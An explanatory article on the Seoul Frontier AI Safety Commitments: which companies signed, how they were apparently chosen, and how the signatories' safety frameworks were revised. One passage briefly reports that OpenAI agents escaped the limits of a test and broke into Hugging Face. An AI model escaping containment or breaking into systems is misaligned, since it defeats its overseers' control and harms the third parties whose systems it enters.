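# Who signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and who did not

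## The pledge and the twenty companies on the list

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, along with the first sixteen signatories. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025. Each of the twenty promised to assess the severe risks of its most capable models, set thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining how it does both. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds.

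### The AI Seoul Summit

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. France hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. On the first day of the Seoul summit, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a virtual session for world leaders. On the second day, the two countries' technology ministers, Lee Jong Ho and Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting of ministers, which took place in person according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The hosts' three priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity, by which they meant a fair sharing of AI's benefits.

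The hosts planned to invite a small number of industry leaders to the leaders' session on the first day, to report on how they were keeping the model safety promises they had made at Bletchley. The organisers otherwise reused the Bletchley guest list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Governments also produced documents in Seoul, which are easy to confuse with the company pledge. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), counted ten countries and the European Union as backers of the Seoul Declaration on cooperation between governments. The same group backed a plan for a network of government-backed AI safety institutes. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU agreed to a Ministerial Statement, which set the aim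 of working out shared risk thresholds. The United Arab Emirates joined the Ministerial Statement but not the Declaration. China joined neither, although Zhipu AI of Beijing signed the company pledge.

### What a company agreed to

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents, is titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and dates from September 2024, when the list still had its sixteen original names. Five of the paragraphs deal with risk and form a sequence.

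Each company pledges to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It also pledges to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It then explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, such as by changing how the model behaves or guarding its unreleased weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model). The company also says what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no measure is enough, it commits not to develop or deploy the model.

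Meta's framework, published after Seoul, shows what this looks like in writing. It is one of twelve compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Meta lists threat scenarios, including one in which small groups of low or moderate skill succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta promises to stop developing it.

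In the other three paragraphs, companies promise to assign internal roles and resources for the framework, to be open with the public about how they carry out the pledge, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. The promise of openness excludes anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. In a preamble, companies also affirm a list of existing good practices. These include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protection against insiders who might steal model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to tell whether a picture or recording came from an AI.

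Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments may give "input" on the thresholds, again "as appropriate", and companies commit to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Some early press reports made the pledge sound stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), for instance, reported that the companies had promised to stay below "specific agreed-upon thresholds". No thresholds had been agreed, and the aim of developing a shared set appeared only in the ministers' separate statement. Two companies can therefore both keep the pledge while one releases a model that the other would have held back. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the pledge but argued that thresholds need to be interoperable, so that safety at one developer also protects everyone else. His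 comments appeared in the UK government press release that announced the sixteen names, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many different kinds of work and are at least as capable as "the most advanced models". The definition gives no date and sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so a model that ranked with the best in May 2024 may fall well outside it two years later. This matters because some companies on the list are much closer than others to the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a company that trails the leaders has no obligations for the models it actually makes, although it would still have to publish a framework, because that promise isn't limited to frontier AI. The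 text doesn't specify who decides whether a model qualifies.

### The twenty companies

Under the pledge, a company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The company may consult that government on thresholds and share confidential details with it. The table also assigns companies to countries by headquarters. "AI start-up" here means a company founded to build AI, however large it has grown since.

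| Company | Headquarters | Kind of organisation | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
| Anthropic | United States | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Cohere | Canada | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Google | United States | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
| IBM | United States | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
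| Inflection AI | United States | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Meta | United States | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
| Microsoft | United States | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
| Mistral AI | France | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Naver | South Korea | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
| OpenAI | United States | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Technology conglomerate | 21 May 2024 |
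| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | State research institute | 21 May 2024 |
| xAI | United States | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Zhipu AI (listed as Zhipu.ai) | China | AI start-up | 21 May 2024 |
| Magic | United States | AI start-up | 7 February 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | AI start-up | 7 February 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | AI start-up | 7 February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Chip maker | 7 February 2025 |

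In May 2024, nine of the sixteen companies were American, two were Korean and two Emirati, with one each from China, France and Canada. Since February 2025 the list has had twenty companies, including eleven American and three Chinese, and the other countries' numbers have stayed the same.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which developed the Falcon family of large language models, is the only member of the list that is not an ordinary company. G42 is also from Abu Dhabi. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported and described the four additions on the day they appeared. MiniMax makes language models and chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. Magic is a Californian company that aims to reach human-level AI by automating research and programming. NVIDIA stands out because it mainly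 designs the chips that others use to train and run their models, though Samsung also makes hardware.

### Two common mistakes about the list

Zhipu AI, G42, Naver, Samsung, Mistral and xAI were all original signatories, though some accounts treat them as later additions. The British press release of 21 May 2024 names all six and includes statements of support from Zhipu's chief executive, G42's group technology chief and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. MLex, reporting on the February 2025 update, described Mistral, Naver and G42 as already on the list and Zhipu as the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had also found that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit.

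The mistake is probably innocent. The press release said the Seoul announcement built on the Bletchley agreements "with expanded list of signatories". Infosecurity Magazine followed it, contrasting a "Western-centric" first list with an expanded one that included Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The first list came from Bletchley in November 2023, where eight of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had made promises about access to their models. A reader who does not know this could easily think the Seoul list itself had been expanded, which did not happen until February 2025.

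The Infosecurity Magazine article's other mistake was listing Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, under Europe with Mistral. Cohere is Canadian, with its head office in Toronto, so Mistral was the only European company on the list in 2024 and still is.

### What being a signatory means

The twenty companies are usually called "signatories", and the text refers to "undersigned organisations", but the published document lists their names without signatures. It opens with the British and South Korean governments announcing that the organisations "have agreed" to the commitments. The document is therefore a statement by two governments about what the companies accepted, which the companies then confirmed in their own words, many of them in the same press release. By contrast, when President Trump and six AI companies concluded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September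 2026, he published it with a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Despite the signatures, that accord creates no regulatory requirements either.

The Seoul commitments are not legally binding. Their opening paragraph calls them "voluntary", and the British government has treated them that way since. In January 2025, in a written answer in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it said it intended to introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, building on the "voluntary commitments" from Seoul and Bletchley.

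The text names no regulator or inspector and has no complaints procedure or penalty. It provides for accountability only through roles and governance inside each company. In the summer of 2025, members of Parliament twice asked the British government what it was doing about compliance. One question, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was about steps to make all the companies honour their promises. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was in discussions with all the major developers about their frameworks. The other question was about Google alone. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was nearly the same, but she also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published. She mentioned no consequences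 in either reply for a company that falls short.

Opinions on the pledge's value differed from the start. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, told Infosecurity Magazine that it felt like "a classic case of empty promises". There was some reason for suspicion. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had yet to give it access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

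Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made the better case for the pledge in the press release. He expected it to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. This argument does not depend on enforcement, because outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework and easily see which companies have published nothing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed the pledge, but he wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment.

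The evidence so far supports Garfinkel's view on visibility and the sceptics' view on consequences. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies had a published framework by December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline. The other eight were easy to identify, but they stayed on the list.

Binding law has begun to require some of what companies pledged in Seoul. California's Senate Bill 53, in the wording that METR reproduces, obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. This duty applies to any developer within the statute's scope, whether or not it signed the Seoul pledge, and the statute does not make the pledge enforceable against companies outside that scope.

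Doubts about voluntary pledges have grown in Parliament too. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient. She did not single out the Seoul pledge, but her question covers it, and OpenAI is one of its original signatories.

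### Leaving the list, and changes since 2025

The text has no provisions for withdrawal, removal, expiry or the admission of new companies. The closest is a sentence that lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they tell the public and give their reasons. This applies only to how a company meets the three outcomes, not to the outcomes themselves, but it is broad enough that a company could raise one of its thresholds, explain why, and remain within the letter of the pledge.

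A company that wanted to leave could presumably just announce it. It is unclear whether the British government, which keeps the list, would then remove the company's name, or whether it would remove a company that had plainly broken its commitments. As of June 2026, the update history of the government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed only its first publication on 21 May 2024 and the addition of further organisations on 7 February 2025, with no removals.

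Companies have since made other pledges, each with its own list of signatories. The first to cause confusion was the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which fourteen companies agreed to at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024, a day after the first sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were announced. TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* reported the two side by side. The Business Pledge is broader and includes promises to improve daily life, especially for socially vulnerable people. The list in ["The World and Japan" Database] shows who joined it.

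According to "The World and Japan" Database (2024), a Japanese archive of diplomatic documents, eight companies agreed to both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Business Pledge: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom joined only the Business Pledge, as did Cisco in August 2024.

Three more pledges followed in the last months of 2026. All six companies behind the White House accord of September (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA) are on the Seoul list. Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere) are Seoul signatories, and the other five (Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI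 and Synthesia) are not. The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development, followed in early December and grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are among the firms behind them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

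## How companies came to be on the list

Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have published criteria for choosing the companies. British ministers don't seem to have explained the choice in Parliament either. The July 2025 question about the signatories recorded by Parallel Parliament was about compliance. Apart from one report about Chinese companies, any account of how officials chose the companies is inferred from the list itself.

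### What the governments said

The UK government wrote in its press release of 21 May 2024 that the sixteen companies "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world" and that their pledge built on the Bletchley agreements with an expanded list of signatories. Neither statement gives a criterion for choosing companies. "Significant" could refer to the quality of a company's models, its size or its importance at home. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that the agreement brought "better representation across the globe", so officials evidently also cared about geographical range.

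It isn't clear who approached whom. According to the British release, the two governments "secured commitment" from the companies, which sounds as though officials approached them. But in the same release, the South Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, said global AI companies had established the commitments in collaboration with the governments. None of the executives quoted there mentions an invitation. G42's technology chief was "proud to join this coalition" and Amazon's general counsel was "proud to endorse" the commitments, but neither explained how his company got involved.

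The exception is Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they had come to see Chinese participation as critical. He did not name the companies, say how many there were, report their answers or give a source. Singer was well placed to hear about the approach, since Carnegie took part in both summits and its president endorsed the pledge in the press release, but his is a single account.

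Two freedom-of-information replies explain how the UK's AI Safety Institute chose guests for a conference on safety frameworks, but not how companies came to be on the list of signatories. The institute announced the invitation-only conference in September 2024, to be held in San Francisco that November, and a member of the public asked how it had selected the guests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) said that priority went to employees of signatory companies who were working on the commitments, followed by researchers in related areas. When the requester asked for more detail, the department's second *Response* (2024) explained that it looked for researchers with a record of high-quality work and had room for 90 people.

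The second reply could also mislead. It lists more than forty organisations, including Stanford University and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after the words "The signatories to the commitments are researchers from". These organisations were invited to the conference, so the wording must be a slip.

### The companies Britain already knew

Most of the sixteen had dealt with the British government before. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, said it would be limited to about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had 40 entries for industry and related organisations, including thirteen of the sixteen Seoul companies. The Technology Innovation Institute was listed under academia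 and civil society, and G42 and Zhipu AI were not on the list.

A smaller group of companies at Bletchley matches the Seoul list more closely. On the summit's last day, governments and company leaders recognised the importance of working together to test new models for national security, safety and societal risks. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All nine agreed to the Seoul commitments six months later.

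Seven of those nine, all but Mistral and xAI, had dealt with governments even earlier. They were the first companies to make the White House commitments, in July 2023. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government also asked them to set out their safety policies in nine areas (So8res, 2023, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*).

Companies joined the White House commitments in three waves, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists in full. The first seven joined in July 2023, and all of them were original Seoul signatories. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the eight that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability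 AI. Of these, only Cohere and IBM were original Seoul signatories. Apple joined in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. According to the British press release, the Seoul pledge built on the American commitments, among others.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is an even narrower group. Wang and colleagues list its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed the Seoul commitments. When the researchers scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept their White House promises, these six ranked highest, each with at least 60% against an average of 53%. Governments looking for companies that had done some safety work would have found these six first.

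The table compares the twenty signatories with these earlier groups and with the Seoul summit's official participant list. The first sixteen rows list the original signatories.

| Company | Bletchley attendee | Bletchley testing statement | White House commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
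| Cohere | Yes | No | September 2023 | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | No | September 2023 | No | Yes |
| Inflection AI | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
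| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes (as academia) | No | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| Magic | No | No | No | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | No | No | No | No |
| 01.AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | September 2023 | No | No |

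Seven companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, nine joined the testing statement at Bletchley, and sixteen agreed to the Seoul commitments, which now have twenty signatories. No company dropped out between one stage and the next.

Prior participation therefore accounts for fourteen of the original sixteen, but it doesn't explain why so many other Bletchley guests didn't sign. Some had no obvious reason to sign a pledge about frontier models. Arm designs chips, Darktrace sells cybersecurity and techUK is a trade body. But Aleph Alpha, Alibaba, Databricks, Salesforce, Stability AI and Tencent had models of their own, and none joined.

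The Seoul participants match the signatories much more closely. The UK government listed seventeen companies as taking part, and fourteen agreed to the commitments, all but LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent. Bletchley had more than twice as many companies, but Britain had expected a smaller event in Korea from the start. The UK government's closing release from Bletchley, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described the Korean meeting as a "mini virtual summit".

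This close match doesn't show which came first. The organisers may have asked companies already coming to the summit to sign, or invited companies because they had agreed to sign. Attendance can't have been a strict condition, because Zhipu and Inflection signed but aren't on the participants list. That list may also have gaps. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China's delegation includes "top companies", but the list has only one Chinese company, Tencent.

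### Whether these were the strongest developers

Some companies were presumably on the list because they were building frontier models. The first version of the White House commitments, which applied to models more powerful than the best then available, had recently named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of existing models. Their developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, are all on the Seoul list. By May 2024 Meta belonged in this group too, since it had just released Llama 3, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time. Mistral, xAI and Cohere were also training competitive language models, though none of them led the field.

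Capability does not explain the rest of the list well. IBM, Samsung, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute had all built language models, but few people would have ranked those models with the leaders. Inflection was on the list even though Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months earlier, in March 2024. Until then it had been a serious contender.

The mismatch is clearest in China. According to Singer, Zhipu ranked third in market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses. By January 2025 he considered Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 arguably world-class, and he noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Those models came out after the Seoul summit, and DeepSeek was still little known in May 2024, so it would be unfair to expect the organisers to have foreseen all this. But Alibaba and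 Tencent were already well known, and both had attended the Bletchley summit.

When the White House admitted a second group of companies to its own commitments in September 2023, it changed their scope to cover models more powerful than each company's own best, as Wang and colleagues point out. That gave companies behind the leaders, such as IBM, something definite to promise. The Seoul drafters admitted similar companies but kept a definition tied to the most advanced models in the world. The list would probably have been shorter if frontier capability had been the test for admission.

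### The Korean hosts and the wider map

Four companies from South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, took part, but only Naver and Samsung agreed to the commitments. Both had attended the Bletchley summit. LG AI Research and SK Telecom had not, and they joined only the Seoul AI Business Pledge the following day. Previous contact distinguishes the four companies better than nationality does, although hosting may have made it easier for Naver and Samsung to agree.

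Britain was also a host, but no company headquartered there signed. The closest is Google DeepMind, the London laboratory listed beside its parent company. Stability AI, also from London, did not sign, although it had attended the Bletchley summit and made the White House commitments.

Geographical spread explains more. Eight of the nine companies in the Bletchley testing statement were American and the other was French. The Seoul list added Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of these seven, only IBM is American, and the others are from Canada, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. The British government advertised this spread in the headline of its press release, which described the companies as "spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East", and the release named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute first.

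The organisers' wish for a spread of companies also explains why Zhipu and G42, the two original signatories that had not been to Bletchley, were on the list. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not among the governments in the testing session, so a Chinese company was unlikely to join the list that way. Singer reports that the organisers approached one separately.

Still, a list chosen for geographic spread would look rather different. The Emirates have two signatories and Japan and Germany have none, although Sony and the German developer Aleph Alpha were both at Bletchley. American companies also kept their share, making up half of the industry organisations at Bletchley, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), and nine of the sixteen signatories at Seoul.

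The most plausible account combines the motives. Officials seem to have started with the leading American developers they already knew, kept other willing companies that had attended the Bletchley summit, and sought others from China and the Gulf. This account fits all sixteen signatories, but an explanation with so many parts would also fit many other lists.

### The four additions of February 2025

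On Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA to the list on its web page without giving a reason. MLex noticed the change the same day and asked the British technology ministry for comment, but got no response. There seems to have been no press release about the additions, although the May 2024 announcement had come with one full of endorsements.

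NVIDIA is the only one of the four that took part in the earlier groups. It attended Bletchley and announced its support for the White House commitments in September 2023, on the day its chief scientist testified to a US Senate subcommittee about generative AI. Given that history, it would be expected to be an original signatory. The organisers may have left it out because it mainly makes chips, or they may have asked and had to wait nine months for it to agree.

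MiniMax and 01.AI had endorsed a similar domestic pledge, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. On 28 January, Singer suggested that the domestic pledge might lead more Chinese companies to join the Seoul list in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI joined it ten days later. Given the timing, the two pledges may be connected, but the December pledge can't have been enough by itself, because fourteen of its seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, stayed off the Seoul list.

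The San Francisco conference in November 2024 was another possible route, since it brought signatories together with outsiders working on the same problems. But none of the four later joiners is among the organisations the department named that October. The department did name Hugging Face and Scale AI, but neither has joined.

It is unknown whether the four companies applied or the British government asked them to sign. Either is plausible because the Paris summit was so close. Britain had an interest in showing that the pledge was still growing, and a company might have wanted to arrive at the summit as a signatory.

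### Not asked, declined or no answer

The list names only the companies that agreed, so it doesn't show why others are absent. An absent company may never have heard from the organisers, or it may have refused, not replied, or still been deciding when the summit began. For most of these companies there is no evidence of refusal, though commentators often treat absence that way.

The evidence is best for China, where Singer says the organisers approached more than one company. Only Zhipu signed in May 2024, so if he is right, at least one other company declined or didn't answer in time. He adds that the low turnout was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". He doesn't say whether the organisers approached DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

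Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom were at the Seoul summit, so the organisers could easily have asked them to sign, but there is no public record that they did. There is even less evidence about whether Apple, Aleph Alpha and most of the other non-signatories were asked.

Much of this might be recoverable. The British technology department took a week to answer the first question about its conference guests. The same law covers its correspondence with companies before Seoul, subject to exemptions, but nobody seems to have requested it.

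## The American signatories, from OpenAI to xAI and NVIDIA

Eleven of the twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States, and the pledge required much more change from some than from others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing most of what it required. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had to write new safety policies and accept, at least formally, that they might one day have to stop building a model. Inflection, IBM, Magic and NVIDIA weren't obviously building frontier models, so it's hard to say that they risked much.

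### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework at the end of that year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

Under all three frameworks, the company describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and strengthens its safeguards when a model gets close. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses two levels. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model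 reaches "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it.

The Seoul pledge asked these companies for little that they hadn't already promised. They also stood to gain, because their competitors would have to take on similar work. In the UK government's press release, Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, welcomed the pledge as a step towards broader use of practices like the company's Preparedness Framework.

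By signing, the companies gave up some freedom to abandon their safety frameworks. A company that dropped its framework after Seoul would not only break a promise it had made on its own but also have to explain itself to two governments. The constraint was loose, though, because the pledge lets companies revise their approach as the science develops. Makanju said that OpenAI was "particularly glad" about that flexibility.

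All three companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI published a second version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had reached version 3.1 by April 2026. Anthropic has revised its framework most often. It issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.3 in May, and has since moved to version 3.4, according to METR.

Some of these revisions added protections. Google DeepMind now covers harmful manipulation, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has committed to outside audits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reports both changes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine leading developers.

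The same reviewers were less satisfied with who makes the decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its risk assessments. The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Neither arrangement breaks the Seoul pledge, which commits companies to assigning roles and responsibilities but not to giving any of them to people independent of management.

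The companies have also taken time to put their frameworks into practice. Anthropic told the institute that most of its policies and safeguards were fully in operation by mid-2026. The institute recorded OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs two years after Seoul.

### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had made the White House commitments in July 2023, but none of them had a safety framework when they agreed to the Seoul pledge. They had already committed to testing models before release. The Seoul pledge added a commitment to name a level of risk at which they would stop, and they had about nine months to decide on one. All three published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit.

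Meta probably had the most to lose, because it released its Llama models with open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or add safeguards to their copies, so a promise to hold back a dangerous model threatened Meta's way of releasing models. In the press release, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, praised Llama 3 and called open access to the technology essential, but he didn't mention thresholds or holding back a model.

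When Meta set thresholds, it limited them to catastrophes that a model would uniquely enable. The same framework restricted some of Meta's security measures to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

Meta replaced that framework in April 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers a risk only if it meets four conditions:

- It has to be plausible.
- The outcome has to be catastrophic.
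- The outcome has to be "net-new", meaning that nobody could currently bring it about without general-purpose AI.
- The damage has to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The institute's reviewers thought Meta was good at working out how disasters might happen, but complained that it had narrowed the risks it would consider and given its board no power over releases. Meta's new framework covers loss of control over a model, which the original left out. Meta hasn't disclosed what test result for chemical and biological weapons would count as too dangerous.

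Microsoft had less of its own work at stake in May 2024, because the strongest models it sold came from OpenAI, which already had a framework. Microsoft's own framework rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, the rating is high if the model gives meaningful help to someone with a science or engineering education in developing a known threat, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Microsoft uses written descriptions rather than test scores because it wants flexibility while the science is young. This is reasonable, but it will make it harder for outsiders to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

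Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the Seoul pledge was in many ways the culmination of several years' work on global norms. Amazon's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, its developers have to apply appropriate safeguards. The framework also sets conditions for halting deployment, but METR found none for halting development. The Seoul pledge covers both, and Amazon was supposed to use the framework to explain how it would keep that pledge.

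By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework. The table shows which of five elements METR found in each, but not how much each company wrote about them. The length ranged from a sentence to several pages.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Testing for a model's full abilities | Timing of tests |
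|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Four of the companies with a full row have since weakened their promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors, and that OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements if rivals relaxed theirs. They found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier commitments to pause.

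The serious argument for conditions like these is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Google had already written in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, and the companies knew about their competitors when they agreed to it. The pledge was also the nearest thing they had to a joint promise, since most of the rivals they worried about had made it too, and the promise to stop means very little if each company treats its part as conditional on the rest.

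### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company had not made the White House commitments, and its only earlier undertaking of this kind was the Bletchley statement on testing. The Seoul pledge was therefore its first promise to set limits on its own models.

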